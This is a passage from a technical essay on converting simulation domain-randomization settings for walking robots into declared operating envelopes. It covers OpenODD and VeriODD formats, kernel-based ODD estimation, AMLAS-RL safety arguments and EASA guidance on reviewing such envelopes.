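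The argument doesn't apply to every range. The reaching policy's target positions extend 25 cm either way from a central point along one axis, a limit an operator can understand and use. In the gear-insertion tutorial, NVIDIA advises that randomization cover the conditions in which the user wants the real robot to perform. Developers could explain ranges like these to operators and leave the motor gains in the code.

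Developers would need to record the ranges only for each release, because the network on a customer's robot comes from a particular run with a particular configuration. Ranges change too often for anyone to document them all. When a policy doesn't learn, for example, NVIDIA suggests turning randomization off temporarily to see whether the basic task works, and such an experiment doesn't need a formal record.

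Companies may worry that the ranges reveal know-how or weaknesses. Good ranges can take months of work, and competitors could infer from a high lower limit for friction that a robot copes badly with slippery floors. NVIDIA publishes many of its ranges, but it sells computing hardware to robotics companies and benefits when they copy its methods, while a robot maker has more to lose. These concerns are a reason to restrict who sees the ranges, but a company could still show them to an assessor in confidence. They are a weaker reason to withhold the limits of use, which customers need to operate the robot safely.

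The most serious concern is that people would read too much into published ranges. In the H1 walking example, env.yaml gives forward speed commands from 0 to 1.0 meters per second, but the tutorial for running the policy warns that the simulated robot falls over when the linear and angular velocities are set above 0.75. Both refer to the same training task, although the policies may come from different runs. A user who took the training range to mean that the robot can walk at full speed could make it fall.

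The warning protected that user because somebody had run the policy, seen where it failed and published a lower number than the one in the training settings. Keeping the range private would have left the user with no limit at all.

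## How could a randomization configuration be written as a declared envelope?

Developers could turn a randomization configuration into a declared envelope in six steps. No standard prescribes these steps, which are inferred from how engineers write ODDs and from the simulation frameworks' documentation of their settings.

1. List every parameter that training varied and every parameter that it held fixed.
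2. Sort the parameters by purpose.
3. Translate simulator values into quantities that a user can measure.
4. Shrink the limits to the verified region.
5. State which combinations of conditions the envelope excludes.
6. Record the evidence, the simulator version and the policy version.

For a new policy, it is better to choose ranges that match the expected conditions, as LeggedGym-Ex does, but many existing policies have only their ranges.

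### From training settings to limits of use

Suppose the inspection robot's training varied contact friction from 0.3 to 1.2, payload from 0 to 5 kg and speed commands up to 1 m/s, along with the joint and center-of-mass offsets described earlier. More parameters were held fixed, and these are easier to overlook. The simulated floor was always level and rigid, the battery always full and the foot rubber always new. For each of these, the developers have to test other values, exclude them from the envelope, or argue that they make no difference.

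Friction, payload and speed belong in the declared envelope, and the joint offset becomes a maintenance limit. Noise added to account for simulator errors stays in the training record, because a user can't act on it.

A shift supervisor can't judge a floor's friction coefficient by eye but can see whether the concrete is damp. To relate dampness to friction, the developers could fit a weighted block with the robot's foot rubber and drag it across the floor with a force gauge. If the block weighs 50 newtons and takes 25 newtons to keep moving, the coefficient is 0.5. They would repeat this at many spots, dry and damp, and plan around the lowest readings, which might be 0.6 for dry concrete and 0.45 for damp. The declaration can then name the floors, with the measurements kept in the record. Because the simulator's model of contact is simplified, a reading inside the training range only shows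 that a floor is worth testing the robot on.

Payload is more than added mass, because an instrument also shifts the robot's balance. An instrument of mass $m$, mounted a horizontal distance $d$ from the center of mass of a torso of mass $M$, moves the combined center by

$$s = \frac{m\,d}{M+m}$$

The training range allows the center of mass to shift by up to 2 cm, so on a 10 kg torso a 4 kg instrument can sit up to 7 cm forward of the center, compared with 12 cm for the 2 kg instrument in the earlier example. If the developers know the torso's own center of mass only to within 0.5 cm, the instrument can add a shift of only 1.5 cm and has to sit within about 5 cm of the center. Training never raised the center of mass, so only tests can show how high the instrument may sit.

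In the earlier example, nobody had tested the robot on damp concrete with a 4 kg payload. Suppose the developers run that test and the robot falls, but it passes with 2 kg on damp concrete and with 4 kg on dry concrete. The declaration then needs a separate payload limit for each kind of floor.

The developers should also test whether the robot can lie down safely in each condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) uses a similar criterion for remotely operated vehicles, limiting their ODD to conditions in which they can reach a safe state without the remote operator or the data connection.

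The table is an illustration of the resulting declaration, with invented values.

| Item | Illustrative declaration |
|---|---|
| Task | Walk the inspection route in one hall at up to 0.8 m/s |
| Floor | Level concrete, dry or damp |
| Payload on a dry floor | Up to 4 kg, mounted within 5 cm of the torso's center |
| Payload on a damp floor | Up to 2 kg, mounted within 5 cm of the torso's center |
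| Exclusions | Oil, standing water, mats, polished floors, ramps |
| Anything not listed | Outside the envelope |
| Maintenance | Joint calibration within 0.57 degrees, foot rubber within its wear mark |
| Evidence | Floor survey and walking tests of policy 2.3 |
| Training record | Configuration file, simulator version and physics engine for policy 2.3 |

The policy number ties the claim to one trained network. If the engineers retrain it, the declaration lapses until someone shows that the old tests still apply or runs new ones.

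### A format that software can read

A supervisor can use this table, but software requires a stricter format. ASAM (2025), an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, publishes one called OpenODD. Version 1.0.0, released on 3 April 2025, was still current in April 2026. Developers can write an OpenODD description in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), as a spreadsheet, or in ASAM's language for driving scenarios, and convert it between these forms. Isaac Lab's env.yaml is also a YAML file, but putting a friction range into OpenODD wouldn't turn a simulator setting into a limit on use.

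OpenODD supplies a language and leaves the list of conditions to others. Shakeri (2024), in a presentation from the German Aerospace Center, explains that ASAM doesn't intend to develop another taxonomy. Road-vehicle developers can use the one in ISO 34503. Developers of a walking robot would have to add their own attributes. In the concept paper that preceded the standard, ASAM required the language to allow such additions.

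The concept paper separates attributes, which are either present or absent, from parameters, which have a number and a unit. Rain is an attribute, and rainfall in millimeters per hour is a parameter. For the inspection robot, dampness would be an attribute, and payload in kilograms would be a parameter. The paper requires units except for pure ratios, which would prevent confusion like that over LeggedGym-Ex's delay steps.

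The concept paper also shows how adding to a taxonomy can change a permissive ODD. Suppose the robot's taxonomy has no entry for soft mats, and someone later adds one. A restrictive ODD would still exclude mats, but a permissive ODD would now include them, even though nobody has edited the declaration or tested the robot on a mat.

Once ODDs are in a common format, software can compare them. In the concept paper's example, a city lists the conditions that vehicles must expect, and a comparison shows that one vehicle can't handle the city's dense traffic, cyclists, fog or snow. A factory could describe each of its halls the same way. A comparison would then flag the packing hall's polished floor before the supervisor sent the robot there.

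Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, present a tool that checks ODDs written in a similar YAML format. In that style, the inspection robot's floor and payload rules might look like this:

```yaml
usable_conditions:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    floor: concrete
    wetness:
      - dry
      - damp
    payload: <= 4 kg
damp_and_heavy:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    wetness: damp
    payload: > 2 kg
inspection_robot:
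  INCLUDE_AND:
    - usable_conditions
  EXCLUDE_OR:
    - damp_and_heavy
```

VeriODD translates such a file into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make all the formulas true. The solver can check whether the ODD contradicts itself and whether a situation lies inside it. In one example, a parking system supports curved parking lots more than 12 meters long but not snow-covered spots on the shoulder. The solver therefore rejects a 13-meter curved lot when the spot is on a snowy shoulder. In tests with up to 5,000 situations, the running time grew roughly in proportion to their number. Rafie and colleagues list full alignment with OpenODD's YAML format as future work.

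The way solvers work creates two risks for a robot's declaration, though these are inferences and not findings of the VeriODD tests. First, if a typo made "damp_and_heavy" require a payload both above 2 kg and below 1 kg, the exclusion would never apply, but the whole declaration would still pass the consistency check. Checking the exclusion on its own, which VeriODD allows, would reveal the error. Second, if the robot reports its payload but not the floor's wetness, the solver can treat the floor as dry and accept the situation. Developers would need a rule that any unreported condition counts as outside the envelope.

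Robots also have conditions that the usual road categories of scenery, environment and dynamic elements don't cover well. Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, found this problem with farm machines, which drive in order to do another task such as threshing or seeding. They build on OpenODD's concepts and add a work-process layer to an existing six-layer model of road scenarios. The inspection robot could use such a layer because standing still for a sharp photograph has different requirements from walking between machines.

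Felske and colleagues also describe a NATO standard for vehicle mobility that lets users label terrain data as measured, inferred or notional. Robot developers could label friction values the same way, so that readers could tell whether a value came from a drag test or a guess. But robot developers would still lack a shared taxonomy, so two manufacturers could write valid files that define "damp" differently.

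### Why a box is often the wrong shape

The two payload limits in the illustrative declaration depend on the floor, so independent ranges can't express them, just as they couldn't for speed and wetness. A single set of independent ranges would have to include the full load on a damp floor, a combination in which the robot fell, or exclude either damp floors or payloads above 2 kg.

The problem grows with the number of parameters. Imagine eight parameters, each scaled to run from −1 to 1, and a robot that works only if the squares of the eight values add up to at most 1. Any one parameter can reach its limit if the others stay at zero. The working region is an eight-dimensional ball, and the share of the box that it fills is

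$$\frac{\pi^4/24}{2^8} \approx 1.6\%$$

When difficulties add up like this, the robot fails in most of the combinations in the box, though a real working region may not be a ball.

A convex polytope can cut off such corners. It is a region with flat sides, which developers define by linear inequalities. For the inspection robot, one inequality might be

$$\text{payload in kg} \le 10 \times \text{friction} - 2.5$$

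This allows 2 kg at a friction of 0.45 and 4 kg at 0.65. It also allows 3 kg at 0.55, which nobody has tested, so the developers would have to check that performance changes gradually between the two tested points.

In a convex region, the straight line between any two points lies entirely inside the region, so the region has no holes. Suppose the robot walks well with a 1 kg instrument or a 4 kg one, but a 2 kg instrument on a springy mount sways in time with the robot's steps. A convex region that includes payloads of 1 kg and 4 kg must also include 2 kg. Developers can combine several polytopes to leave a gap, but they need to know where the gap is.

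### Drawing the boundary from data

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build the region from recorded conditions instead. Each record that belongs in the ODD becomes an anchor point $x_i$, with one coordinate per parameter. Around each anchor, the method places a bell-shaped function called a kernel:

$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right)$$

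The value $\alpha_i(x)$ is the affinity of condition $x$ to that anchor. It is 1 at the anchor and about 0.61 one kernel width away, and it approaches 0 as the distance grows. The matrix $\Sigma_i$ sets how fast the affinity falls along each parameter.

The method then combines the affinities to all $N$ anchors with a "noisy-OR" formula:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

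A condition one width from a single anchor has an affinity of 0.61, which rises to about 0.85 if the condition is one width from two anchors. Several nearby anchors therefore support a condition more strongly than one does, but the affinity never exceeds 1.

The spacing of the data determines the kernel widths. Anchors with close neighbors get wide kernels, up to about 2.6 times the typical gap when there are 1,000 anchors, so that the kernels join into a continuous region. An isolated anchor gets a narrow kernel. To keep repeated records from distorting these widths, the method first merges records that are too close for the sensors to distinguish. This step would matter for the inspection robot, which walks the same route several times a day.

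A condition counts as inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold $\zeta$. Developers set the threshold using records they kept out of the construction. For example, with 99 such records and a tolerated error of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest affinity among them. If future records come from the same process, the method wrongly excludes at most 10% of those that belong inside. This guarantee doesn't limit how often the method wrongly includes a condition, which is usually the more dangerous mistake for a robot.

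Developers can partly address this by supplying conditions they know are outside the ODD, such as a floor on which the robot fell, and setting a maximum affinity for them below the threshold. The program finds the supplied point whose affinity exceeds this maximum by the most, shrinks the kernel that contributes most to that affinity, and repeats until no supplied point exceeds the maximum. Christensen and colleagues prove that this process always ends. The process guarantees the exclusion of only the supplied points, so a dangerous condition that nobody has recorded could still be inside the ODD.

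They tested the method on artificial regions whose true boundaries they knew. The table compares it with a convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the anchors. Both methods used 1,000 anchors, and the kernel method used a threshold of 0.5. The score is the area shared by the estimated and true regions, divided by the area they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match.

| True region | Kernel method | Convex hull |
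|---|---|---|
| Two separate disks | 0.855 | 0.488 |
| Banana-shaped band | 0.775 | 0.338 |
| Ring | 0.892 | 0.898 |

The convex hull scores well on the ring only because the hole is small, about 6% of the outer disk's area. The hull wrongly includes the whole hole, while the kernel method's errors lie mostly in a thin layer along the boundary. If the hole represented the payloads that make the robot sway, the hull would include all of them, even though it scores slightly higher than the kernel method.

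Several standard statistical methods were slightly more accurate than the kernel method on some of these two-dimensional regions. The kernel method's main advantages for assurance are that it gives the same region regardless of the order of the records, and that it can account for points known to lie outside the region.

The choice of threshold becomes critical as the number of parameters grows. On a region with five parameters, a threshold of 0.5, which a developer might pick as a natural midpoint, wrongly accepted 86% of outside points. With thresholds set from held-out records, the method excluded between 93.6% and 99.8% of outside points across three test regions, including the one with five parameters.

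The aviation test used two parts of an experimental system that advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft, with 622,110 anchors for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part. More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted belonged to the known ODD. But at the thresholds set for a 10% error, it recognized only 59% of the vertical part's ODD and 46% of the horizontal part's, because the recorded flights did not cover large areas of either. Since the known ODDs in this test were boxes of independent ranges, the test can't show that a box would have been wrong. It does show how cautious the method is where data are missing.

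A further experiment removed a region from the vertical ODD where aircraft are within 300 feet of each other in altitude and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from this region. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, and only 0.55% when it was given other points from the region labeled as outside the ODD.

For a robot, the result depends on which records are used as anchors. Values drawn by the simulator would reproduce the trained region, while factory logs would show the conditions the robot encountered, including any in which it nearly fell. To approximate the verified region, the anchors would have to be successful tests, with failed tests marking points known to lie outside it. Christensen and colleagues similarly warn that their method finds where data are dense, not which conditions are safe.

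| Representation | What developers specify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Two limits for each parameter | Includes every combination of extremes |
| Convex polytope | A list of linear inequalities | Can't leave a hole or curve inward |
| Kernel region | Anchors, kernel widths and a threshold | Hard to read, and only as good as the records |

Categories such as floor type are also hard to use with the kernel method, which requires numerical inputs. If developers coded concrete as 1, rubber as 2 and steel as 3, the method would treat concrete as closer to rubber than to steel. The aviation test has a similar flaw, since the kernels treat bearings of −180 and 180 degrees as far apart even though they are the same direction.

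No supervisor could use a region made of hundreds of thousands of anchors. Engineers could instead keep the kernel region as a working document and publish a few simple rules that allow only conditions inside it, though this suggestion is again an inference. The two payload limits in the illustrative declaration are rules of this kind.

### How often each condition occurs

An ODD usually lists conditions without saying how common they are, which makes test results hard to interpret. Suppose the inspection robot completes 99.9% of its rounds on dry concrete and 95% on damp concrete. If half of the test rounds are on damp concrete, it completes about 97.5% of the test rounds overall. In a factory where 5% of rounds are on damp concrete, the same robot completes about 99.7%.

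*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses a "probabilistically extended ontology" (PEON), which adds probabilities to a structured description of the conditions and how they relate. Developers specify the overall probability of each condition and describe dependencies as functions, for example that it is warmer in summer than in winter. Algorithms then fill in the remaining probabilities. Wiesbrock demonstrates this for driverless trains, where a detailed model would otherwise need large tables of conditional probabilities that are hard to maintain.

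A PEON can generate test cases in realistic proportions and help testers determine how many they need. It also lets them reuse old results when conditions change. If new doors let in more rain and 30% of the robot's rounds are on damp concrete, the developers can calculate, without a new test, that its expected success rate drops to 98.4%.

Like a randomization configuration, and unlike an ordinary ODD, a PEON assigns probabilities to conditions. But engineers choose a configuration's probabilities to make training work, while a PEON's should match how often the conditions occur in the factory. These frequencies would complement the declared limits but couldn't replace them, because a supervisor needs to know whether the robot may walk on a damp floor, however rare damp floors are.

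### Policies that have no ranges

Developers can train general-purpose robot policies on recorded demonstrations and video, without a simulator that draws friction or mass from a range. The procedure cannot be applied to policies trained this way, because they have no randomization configuration to translate.

The objection is right about the first two steps, which start from the training parameters, but the later steps depend on tests that developers can run on any policy. Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, argue that all software, including software that learns, has an ODD whether or not anyone has written it down. They define an ODD by pairing each context with how well the system has to perform in it. A general-purpose policy would therefore have different limits for carrying a box and for pouring coffee, even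 in the same room. On this view, developers would have to discover the envelope, which may not be practical.

Developers can estimate the envelope from data, as in the kernel method, but training data are a poor basis for this. A demonstration shows that a person could do the task in those conditions, but the policy may still fail in them. In Li and colleagues' banana experiment, for example, Pi 0.5 often failed even at positions that its training covered. Videos also rarely record friction or mass, so those coordinates of an anchor point would usually have no values.

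Test results are a better basis, but a general-purpose policy needs a great many of them. Testing every combination of five values for each of eight parameters would take 390,625 trials. At two minutes each, one robot would need about a year and a half of continuous work to test one version of the policy on one task. If developers tested far fewer combinations, the kernel method would leave much of the policy's real ability outside the envelope, as it did with the unvisited parts of the aviation ODDs. Christensen and colleagues also haven't tested how well their method works when records are wrongly labeled or when conditions change between development and use.

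The reply therefore works for narrow claims. A developer could declare that a general-purpose policy may load a certain set of mugs into one model of dishwasher under ordinary kitchen lighting, and exclude everything else. This envelope would cover much less than the policy can do, but it would be small enough to test. Developers of a policy trained with domain randomization would need the same kind of tests, though they could use their randomization ranges to help choose which parameters to vary.

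## How could a reviewer check the declared envelope?

A reviewer who hadn't worked on the inspection robot would need the declaration, the randomization configuration and the test records. The review would have to answer four questions:

- Does the declaration cover every condition that affects how well the robot walks?
- What evidence supports each limit?
- Do the tests cover the whole envelope, including combinations of conditions?
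- Is the simulator accurate in the conditions where the developers rely on it?

The illustrative declaration allows foot rubber worn down to a wear mark, but the simulated rubber was always new, so the reviewer would ask whether anyone had tested worn feet on damp concrete. It also allows speeds up to 0.8 m/s, and the reviewer would check whether the tests with a 4 kg payload were run at that speed.

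Conditions missing from the declaration, like air temperature in the take-off example from Kaakai and colleagues, are harder to find. The reviewer could look for them by walking the robot's route with factory staff, reading the fault reports of similar robots, and using prompt lists like those in UL 4600.

The closest published methods are AMLAS-RL, from the University of York, and guidance from the European aviation regulator. Neither was written for randomization configurations, so applying either to the inspection robot is an inference.

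### A safety argument in six stages

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) introduced AMLAS-RL in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. It adapts AMLAS, a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learned component. AMLAS was designed for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. At each of six stages, developers gather evidence and write part of the safety argument. They return to an earlier stage if a requirement is not met.

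Their example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. It has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all in random positions. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

**Stage 1, safety scoping.** Developers describe the operating environment and set safety requirements that don't depend on the technology. The vehicle has three:

- It must reach the goal before its energy runs out, with a probability of at least 0.6.
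- It must spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- Its probability of hitting the obstacle must be at most 0.1.

The inspection robot's developers would write the declared envelope at this stage, before training, instead of deriving it from old randomization ranges.

In Stage 2, developers translate the safety requirements into a form that engineers can build to, such as a maximum rate of missed objects for an object detector. The policy controls all of the vehicle's movement, so its requirements stay the same. Engineers have to judge whole sequences of actions, because it is hard to call a single wheel command safe or unsafe.

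The simulator and the training plan enter the argument at Stage 3, data management. This stage produces datasets in supervised learning, but in AMLAS-RL it produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. The training plan can specify the simulator and how episodes run and end, so a randomization configuration would fit naturally into it. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers can't see while they build the system.

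The vehicle's training plan places every object uniformly at random and starts with 500 episodes. To encourage exploration, an episode can last 500 steps, twice as long as the energy supply allows. The training conditions therefore deliberately exceed the vehicle's operating limits, and the argument includes the reason.

In stage 4, model learning, developers train the policy, log their design choices, including the reward function, and run the internal tests. The vehicle met all three requirements in these tests.

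In stage 5, verification, the separate team ran 500 trials with random positions and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 meters from the obstacle. It used another 5,000 trials to estimate how often the vehicle moves between simplified states, then calculated the probability of each outcome with a program called a model checker.

| Result | Requirement | Internal tests | Random positions | Starts near the obstacle | Model checker |
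|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, and Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3 to revise the plans.

In stage 6, deployment, developers test the policy inside the complete system and log its errors, including the sequence of events before each one. The vehicle would reach this stage only after passing verification.

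The failure resembles one in a rare corner of a randomization range, because random placement seldom puts the vehicle near the obstacle. The ring between 0.2 and 0.3 meters covers about 0.16 square meters. In a 4-by-4-meter arena, about 1% of starts would fall inside it, or about five of the 500 training episodes.

A reviewer could also question the results that passed. With 500 trials, a success rate of 60.8% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 65%, so the true rate could be below the required 60%. For the 250 starts near the obstacle, the interval is about 51% to 64%, so the shortfall there could be due to chance.

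The evidence on unsafe zones has a different weakness. The requirement limits each mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the results are averages across missions. If three quarters of missions spent 10 steps there and the rest spent 32, the average would be 15.5, even though a quarter of the missions broke the limit. The reviewer would need the share of missions that exceeded it.

None of these tests involved a real vehicle. Imrie and colleagues assume that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, which removes the sim-to-real gap from the example. They plan a follow-up in which a physical robot trains in simulation first.

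### Four tests of a training configuration

In stage 3, developers also write data requirements under four headings: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Imrie and colleagues explain how each heading applies to a simulator and a training plan. The table's last column extends the headings to the inspection robot.

| Property | What it requires of training in simulation | A reviewer's question about the inspection robot |
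|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Simulated inputs resemble those of the deployed system | Do the simulated joint sensors have the noise and delay of the real ones? |
| Accuracy | The simulator reproduces real dynamics | Do the feet slip as far in simulation as they do on damp concrete? |
| Balance | Training explores widely and revisits states where appropriate | How often does training combine a damp floor with a heavy instrument? |
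| Completeness | The simulator adequately covers the operating environment | Does training include worn feet and a weak battery? |

A configuration can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the robot makes most of its rounds on damp concrete, with friction between 0.45 and 0.50 and a payload between 1.5 and 2 kg. The training ranges of 0.3 to 1.2 for friction and 0 to 5 kg for payload include all of these conditions, so the configuration is complete in this respect. But only about one training episode in 180 has both friction and payload within the factory's usual ranges, so the configuration may be poorly balanced for this factory.

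The ranges provide some evidence about completeness and balance, but almost none about accuracy. A reviewer can't tell from a friction range of 0.3 to 1.2 whether the simulator computes slipping correctly.

Even the balance of the training data depends on more than the ranges. Imrie and colleagues note that the reward function, which developers write in stage 4, influences which states the policy explores and so affects the data properties from stage 3. If the inspection robot's reward strongly favors a level body, for example, the policy may rarely tilt the robot late in training and get little practice at recovering. The reviewer would have to check logs of what the robot did in training as well as the values the sampler drew.

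### Two levels of operating conditions

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates the conditions for a whole system from those for its machine-learned part. Its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2, March 2024) sets out objectives that EASA expects to use in future approvals. The paper isn't binding and excludes reinforcement learning.

EASA calls the system's operating conditions the "operational domain" and uses "ODD" for a more detailed description at the level of the learned component. The ODD in J3016 is closer to EASA's operational domain than to EASA's ODD.

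For the inspection robot, the operational domain might include "damp concrete". The policy's ODD would then contain a friction range, along with parameters that matter only to the policy, such as sensor noise. EASA's examples of these include a camera's contrast and blur from vibration. Developers have to trace each parameter to its counterpart in the operational domain, if it has one. A reviewer could use these links to find a floor type with no friction range, or a friction range that doesn't correspond to any floor type.

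The learned component's range can be narrower than the system's, as in the take-off example, or, in exceptional cases, wider. One parameter's range can also depend on another's value. For example, the inspection robot's payload limit depends on the floor.

Developers use this ODD both to select training data and to monitor data in operation. If they trained within one set of limits and monitored against another, the monitor might accept conditions that the training data never covered.

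EASA expects experts on the system and experts on the learned component to review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies. For the inspection robot, a floor specialist might notice that cleaning leaves a slippery film, while a simulation engineer might notice that the range applies only to the feet, not to the contact.

Some requirements arise only during development. Suppose the inspection robot's policy can't learn to walk at a friction of 0.3, and the engineers raise the lower limit to 0.45. Under EASA's approach, they would have to pass this new requirement to the people who assess the whole system's safety. Those people might put a barrier around the oily press, which the training team couldn't do by changing the randomization range.

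### Counting the cells

EASA suggests checking whether a dataset is complete by dividing the space of operating parameters into cells and counting the data points in each one. Dividing friction and payload into five bins each gives the inspection robot 25 cells, one of which covers friction from 0.30 to 0.48 and payloads from 0 to 1 kg. If a cell is empty, the data don't include that combination of friction and payload.

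The number of cells grows quickly. Eight parameters with five bins each produce 390,625 cells, the same number of combinations as in the earlier estimate for testing a general-purpose policy.

Filling the cells at random takes many more draws than there are cells, because some cells get several points before others get any. If every cell is equally likely, then after $n$ draws the expected share of empty cells is about

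$$e^{-n/390{,}625}$$

After 390,625 draws, about 37% of the cells would still be empty. Filling every cell would take about 5.3 million draws on average. Each of Cha and colleagues' humanoid training runs amounted to about 393,000 full-length episodes, so with one draw per episode, each run would leave more than a third of such a grid empty.

Testing takes even more work, because one successful trial is weak evidence of reliability. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time in one cell, developers would need 299 random trials there without a failure. Doing this for every cell would take about 117 million trials.

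A full cell can also hide a failure. In an earlier example, the policy fell whenever friction was below 0.327. Only 15% of the lowest friction bin lies below that value, so one random test in the bin would miss the failure 85% of the time. Narrower bins would help, but ten bins per parameter would produce 100 million cells.

Reviewers can reduce the work by removing impossible combinations and using narrow bins only where performance changes quickly. They could also test every pair of values instead of every full combination. Eight parameters with five bins each form 28 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of bins, for a total of 700. Each trial covers 28 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen trials can cover them all. This approach could miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide, such as worn feet, a damp floor and a weak battery.

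EASA considers cell counting insufficient. Drawing on the MLEAP research project, it concludes that developers must assess completeness case by case with several methods, and that most cases need extensive expert judgment. It treats representativeness, meaning that the data follow the right distribution, as a separate property. For a single parameter such as friction, a reviewer can use a standard statistical test to compare the training distribution with measurements from the factory. Engineers may deliberately train more often on difficult floors, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, but they should be able to explain it.

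### Is the simulator credible there?

A simulator can be accurate in one part of the envelope and wrong in another. The inspection robot's simulator might reproduce walking on dry concrete well but underestimate how far a foot slides on damp concrete. A reviewer therefore has to assess the simulator's credibility for particular conditions and a particular use.

EASA requires developers to document the "credit" they seek from the training environment, meaning how much of the safety argument rests on it, and to qualify the environment accordingly. If the inspection robot's developers use the simulator only for training and test every declared condition on the real robot, errors in the simulator may produce a bad policy, but the tests can still reveal this. If simulated trials replace some of the real ones, a simulator error could affect both the policy and the evidence for it.

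In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI-based tools. A tool might not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without that verification, the tool needs qualification at a level that matches the risk.

The concept paper also says that test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for instance at or beyond the edge of an aircraft's flight envelope. Real tests there can be dangerous, so simulation is especially useful. But developers usually have the fewest real measurements for checking the simulator in those same conditions.

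A reviewer could ask the inspection robot's developers to run the same policy in simulation and on the real robot under matching conditions. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Condition | Foot slip per step in simulation | Foot slip per step on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Dry concrete, no payload | 4 mm | 5 mm |
| Dry concrete, 4 kg payload | 5 mm | 6 mm |
| Damp concrete, 2 kg payload | 9 mm | 21 mm |

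These results would support using simulated trials to fill gaps between the tested payloads on dry concrete. On damp concrete, the reviewer should accept only real tests until the developers correct the simulator. Comparing falls alone could miss the simulator's error, because the robot might stay upright in all three conditions.

The comparison also has to use the policy under review. A simulator accurate enough for a cautious gait may not be accurate enough for one that needs precise timing, like the bounding gait that failed on real platforms in Kordos and colleagues' experiments.

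### Aviation's rules for reinforcement learning

European aviation authorities are still working out how to approve reinforcement learning. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and is meant to support the use of AI in aviation without lowering current safety levels.

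The NPA covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It applies to systems that assist people (Level 1) or work in a team with them (Level 2), and to supervised and unsupervised learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA plans to extend the framework to reinforcement learning later. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

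EASA has updated its guidance faster than its rules. On 3 June 2026, it released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments were due by 12 August. A policy like the inspection robot's, which learns by reinforcement and works unattended, would fall within the scope of Proposed Issue 03 but not of the NPA.

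*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, says that EASA uses the operational domain and ODD as a "proxy" for traceability because engineers can't trace a learned system's behavior to individual requirements. It adds that assurance covers training scenarios as well as training data. A randomization configuration produces such scenarios, so a reviewer could reasonably ask to see it under this approach.

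In *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024) propose a different basis for certification, the application's criticality and autonomy. For the inspection robot, this could mean requiring less evidence if it walks in a fenced hall under supervision than if it works unattended among people.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them, and proposes a framework to do so. The framework first describes how people will use the system, then its operational domain and functions, and derives the learned component's ODD from these. It is for AI in general, but the same steps could show why a policy needs a particular friction range.

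These proposals mostly complement AMLAS-RL. AMLAS-RL connects requirements, training and tests in one argument, but leaves the team to decide how much testing is enough, as with the vehicle's 500 trials. A scale based on criticality and autonomy could help set that amount, and deriving the ODD systematically could determine which conditions to test.

### Can a review create unearned confidence?

Extensive documentation can make a robot look safer than it is. Reviewers may check that each document exists without checking whether the robot works, and customers may trust the approval more than they would have trusted the developer. EASA touches on a related danger in its conference paper when it advises authorities to consider the themes of its framework together, not as separate checklists.

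Even the AMLAS-RL example contains an error that a reviewer would miss by checking only that every requirement has a formula. Imrie and colleagues define state 2 as a collision and state 3 as reaching the goal, but their requirement formulas swap the two numbers. Read literally, the formulas require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions. The reported results make sense only with the intended meanings, so this is probably a slip in the write-up.

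A review can include checks whose results the developers don't control. The vehicle passed its developers' tests and then missed two requirements in tests the developers hadn't seen. For the inspection robot, the reviewer could load the configuration into the named version of the simulator and measure the contact friction. That measurement would expose a wrong priority setting that had removed slippery floors from training.

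The reviewer could also choose conditions from the envelope at random and watch the real robot walk. If it fails in a share $f$ of those conditions, the probability that $n$ tests reveal at least one failure is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

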